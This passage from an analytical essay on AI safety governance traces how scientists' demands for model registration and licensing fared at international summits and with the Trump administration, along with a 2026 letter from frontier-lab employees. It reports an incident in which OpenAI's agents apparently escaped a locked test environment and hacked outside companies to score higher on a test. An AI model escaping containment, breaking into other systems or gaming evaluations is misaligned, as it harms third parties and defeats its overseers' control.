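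However, the scientists were probably drawing on their own work. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the launch with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Even with sympathetic people involved, the passage gives the purpose of registration without calling for a register.

Singer and colleagues found that the association did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. They wrote in June 2025 that it had yet to produce substantive safety policies inside China, and they suspect the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, but these are also industry promises.

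There are hints that scientists have influenced China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Seven months earlier the Venice scientists had proposed agreements on emergency preparedness. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind the association may be affecting how China's leaders think. That is a reasonable guess, but the summary's wording is weak evidence for it, because Chinese law has used similar terms for floods and epidemics since 2007.

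Ideas also travelled from governments to scientists. The creation of the British and American institutes encouraged Chinese experts to seek one of their own. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry supporting discussions about an international institution for AI in October 2023, almost a year before the Venice scientists proposed an international body. Where a Chinese policy and a scientists' statement agree, either could have influenced the other, or both could have drawn on an earlier discussion.

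### Reasons to decline

Governments had defensible reasons to reject the demands. The scientists never justified the one-third figure for safety spending, gave no number for a compute trigger, and asked for high-confidence safety cases that nobody knows how to write for the most powerful systems. A careful official could accept everything they wrote about the danger and still reject these remedies.

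Vagueness does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Whistleblower protection is easy to define, and many countries already have laws on it, but it did no better than the scientists' other demands. The governments also signed phrases much vaguer than most of what the scientists wrote, such as "other appropriate measures". Vague wording is a serious defect in a law, but it is useful in a declaration because each government can interpret it as it likes. Rishi Sunak's argument against rushing to regulate was the closest any host came to citing a lack of knowledge.

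Disagreement among researchers may have mattered more. In 2023 Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the weights of its models. On 31 October, the day the Oxford statement came out, LeCun and dozens of others signed a statement from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. They argued that open models can make AI safer, and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Ministers going to Bletchley could therefore find eminent computer scientists on both sides of the argument over strict controls.

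Other critics thought the scientists were worrying about the wrong things. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued in 2023 that talk of hypothetical future systems distracts from harm companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Like the scientists, they wanted regulation, but they would not have accepted that the IDAIS signatories spoke for the field.

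In late 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and about 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The dialogue scientists were therefore well within the mainstream when they worried about AI and wanted more safety research, but these answers don't show support for licensing or for a one-third share.

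The signatories don't always agree. Bengio has warned that releasing the weights of increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. In February 2025 Fu Ying, another signatory, replied in the *South China Morning Post* that open models may be easier to misuse but also make problems easier to find. A licensing authority would have to choose between these views when deciding whether to license an open model.

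Cross expects a cohesive group of experts to be more persuasive than a divided one, but divided experts can still influence policy. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) examines the American experts whose ideas about nuclear arms control spread abroad and helped produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They belonged to several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. Disagreement among AI scientists made it easier for governments to refuse their requests, and it probably weakened the case for licensing most. It explains the omission of registration less well, because a government could adopt registration without deciding who was right about extinction.

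### Did the scientists give up first?

Scientists had stopped making most of these demands by 2026, but the dates don't support the idea that governments were following a change in expert advice at the first three summits. Scientists were still asking for registration and a one-third share for safety just before both Bletchley and Seoul, and for registration five months before Paris.

New Delhi is the only summit where a change in the scientists' priorities could explain much of what the declaration left out. In Shanghai the previous July, they had shifted their focus to deception by AI systems. But the clearest evidence that they had dropped their earlier proposals is their London statement, which came two months after the New Delhi summit.

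Governments may well have influenced the scientists instead, by ignoring demands that the scientists then dropped. The scientists may also have decided that some of the new laws were good enough, or that criminals using AI had become the more urgent problem. They have not publicly explained the change. Different people attended each meeting, so some of those who left out a demand in 2026 had never made it.

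The London proposals should be easier for governments to accept because governments already want to stop cyberattacks and bioterrorism, whereas few had given much thought to AI systems escaping human control. The scientists still wanted a legal compact, which goes further than the summit texts. If governments agree to one, it will be evidence that experts have more influence when they attach obligations to a danger that officials already recognise.

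### More than a thousand insiders

If the scientists failed because they were outsiders who asked for too much, insiders who asked for less should have done better. Employees of frontier AI companies tried this in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 names in one version. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a slightly higher count the day after the statement's release. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Dawn Song, one of the dialogue scientists, signed as a vice president at Meta.

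The employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, so that the option would exist, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Governments had been much readier to accept the scientists' requests for this kind of research and preparation than their requests for legal duties.

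The timing was also favourable. Haas expects officials to look for new advice after a crisis. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later that the industry might have to pace development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI endorsing the letter's aim and hoping to contribute to work led by the American government.

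By mid-September leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were supporting a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump called the risks a "hoax" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Congress was divided and inactive, and in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

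Other people had influence with the president. In May Trump abruptly dropped plans to sign an order on purely voluntary controls. Observers blamed his allies in Silicon Valley who oppose government oversight, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. He signed a version of the order twelve days later. A thousand expert signatures are of limited use if a few trusted advisers give the opposite advice. Toke and Krebs accuse scholars of overlooking this kind of competition for influence.

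On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. In the Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". In Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The first position would rule out nearly everything the scientists wanted, while the second would leave room for an American licensing law. In both versions Trump also rejected anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, which leaves little room for such a law.

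Xi Jinping, by contrast, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese scientists in the dialogues have asked for the same thing for years. But this is a statement of principle, which a government can support without registering or licensing any models.

The insiders were numerous and senior, had a recent crisis to point to and made a modest request, but they got no further with the White House than the scientists had. This is evidence against the idea that more specific demands from better-connected people would have been enough. However, four months is a short time to judge by, as the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. The closest thing to progress was the September agreement between the United States and China to continue official talks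 on AI safety, but no public evidence connects it to the letter. Tsinghua CISS, the security research centre that Fu leads, has warned that the two countries' growing restrictions on each other's technology could undermine those talks.
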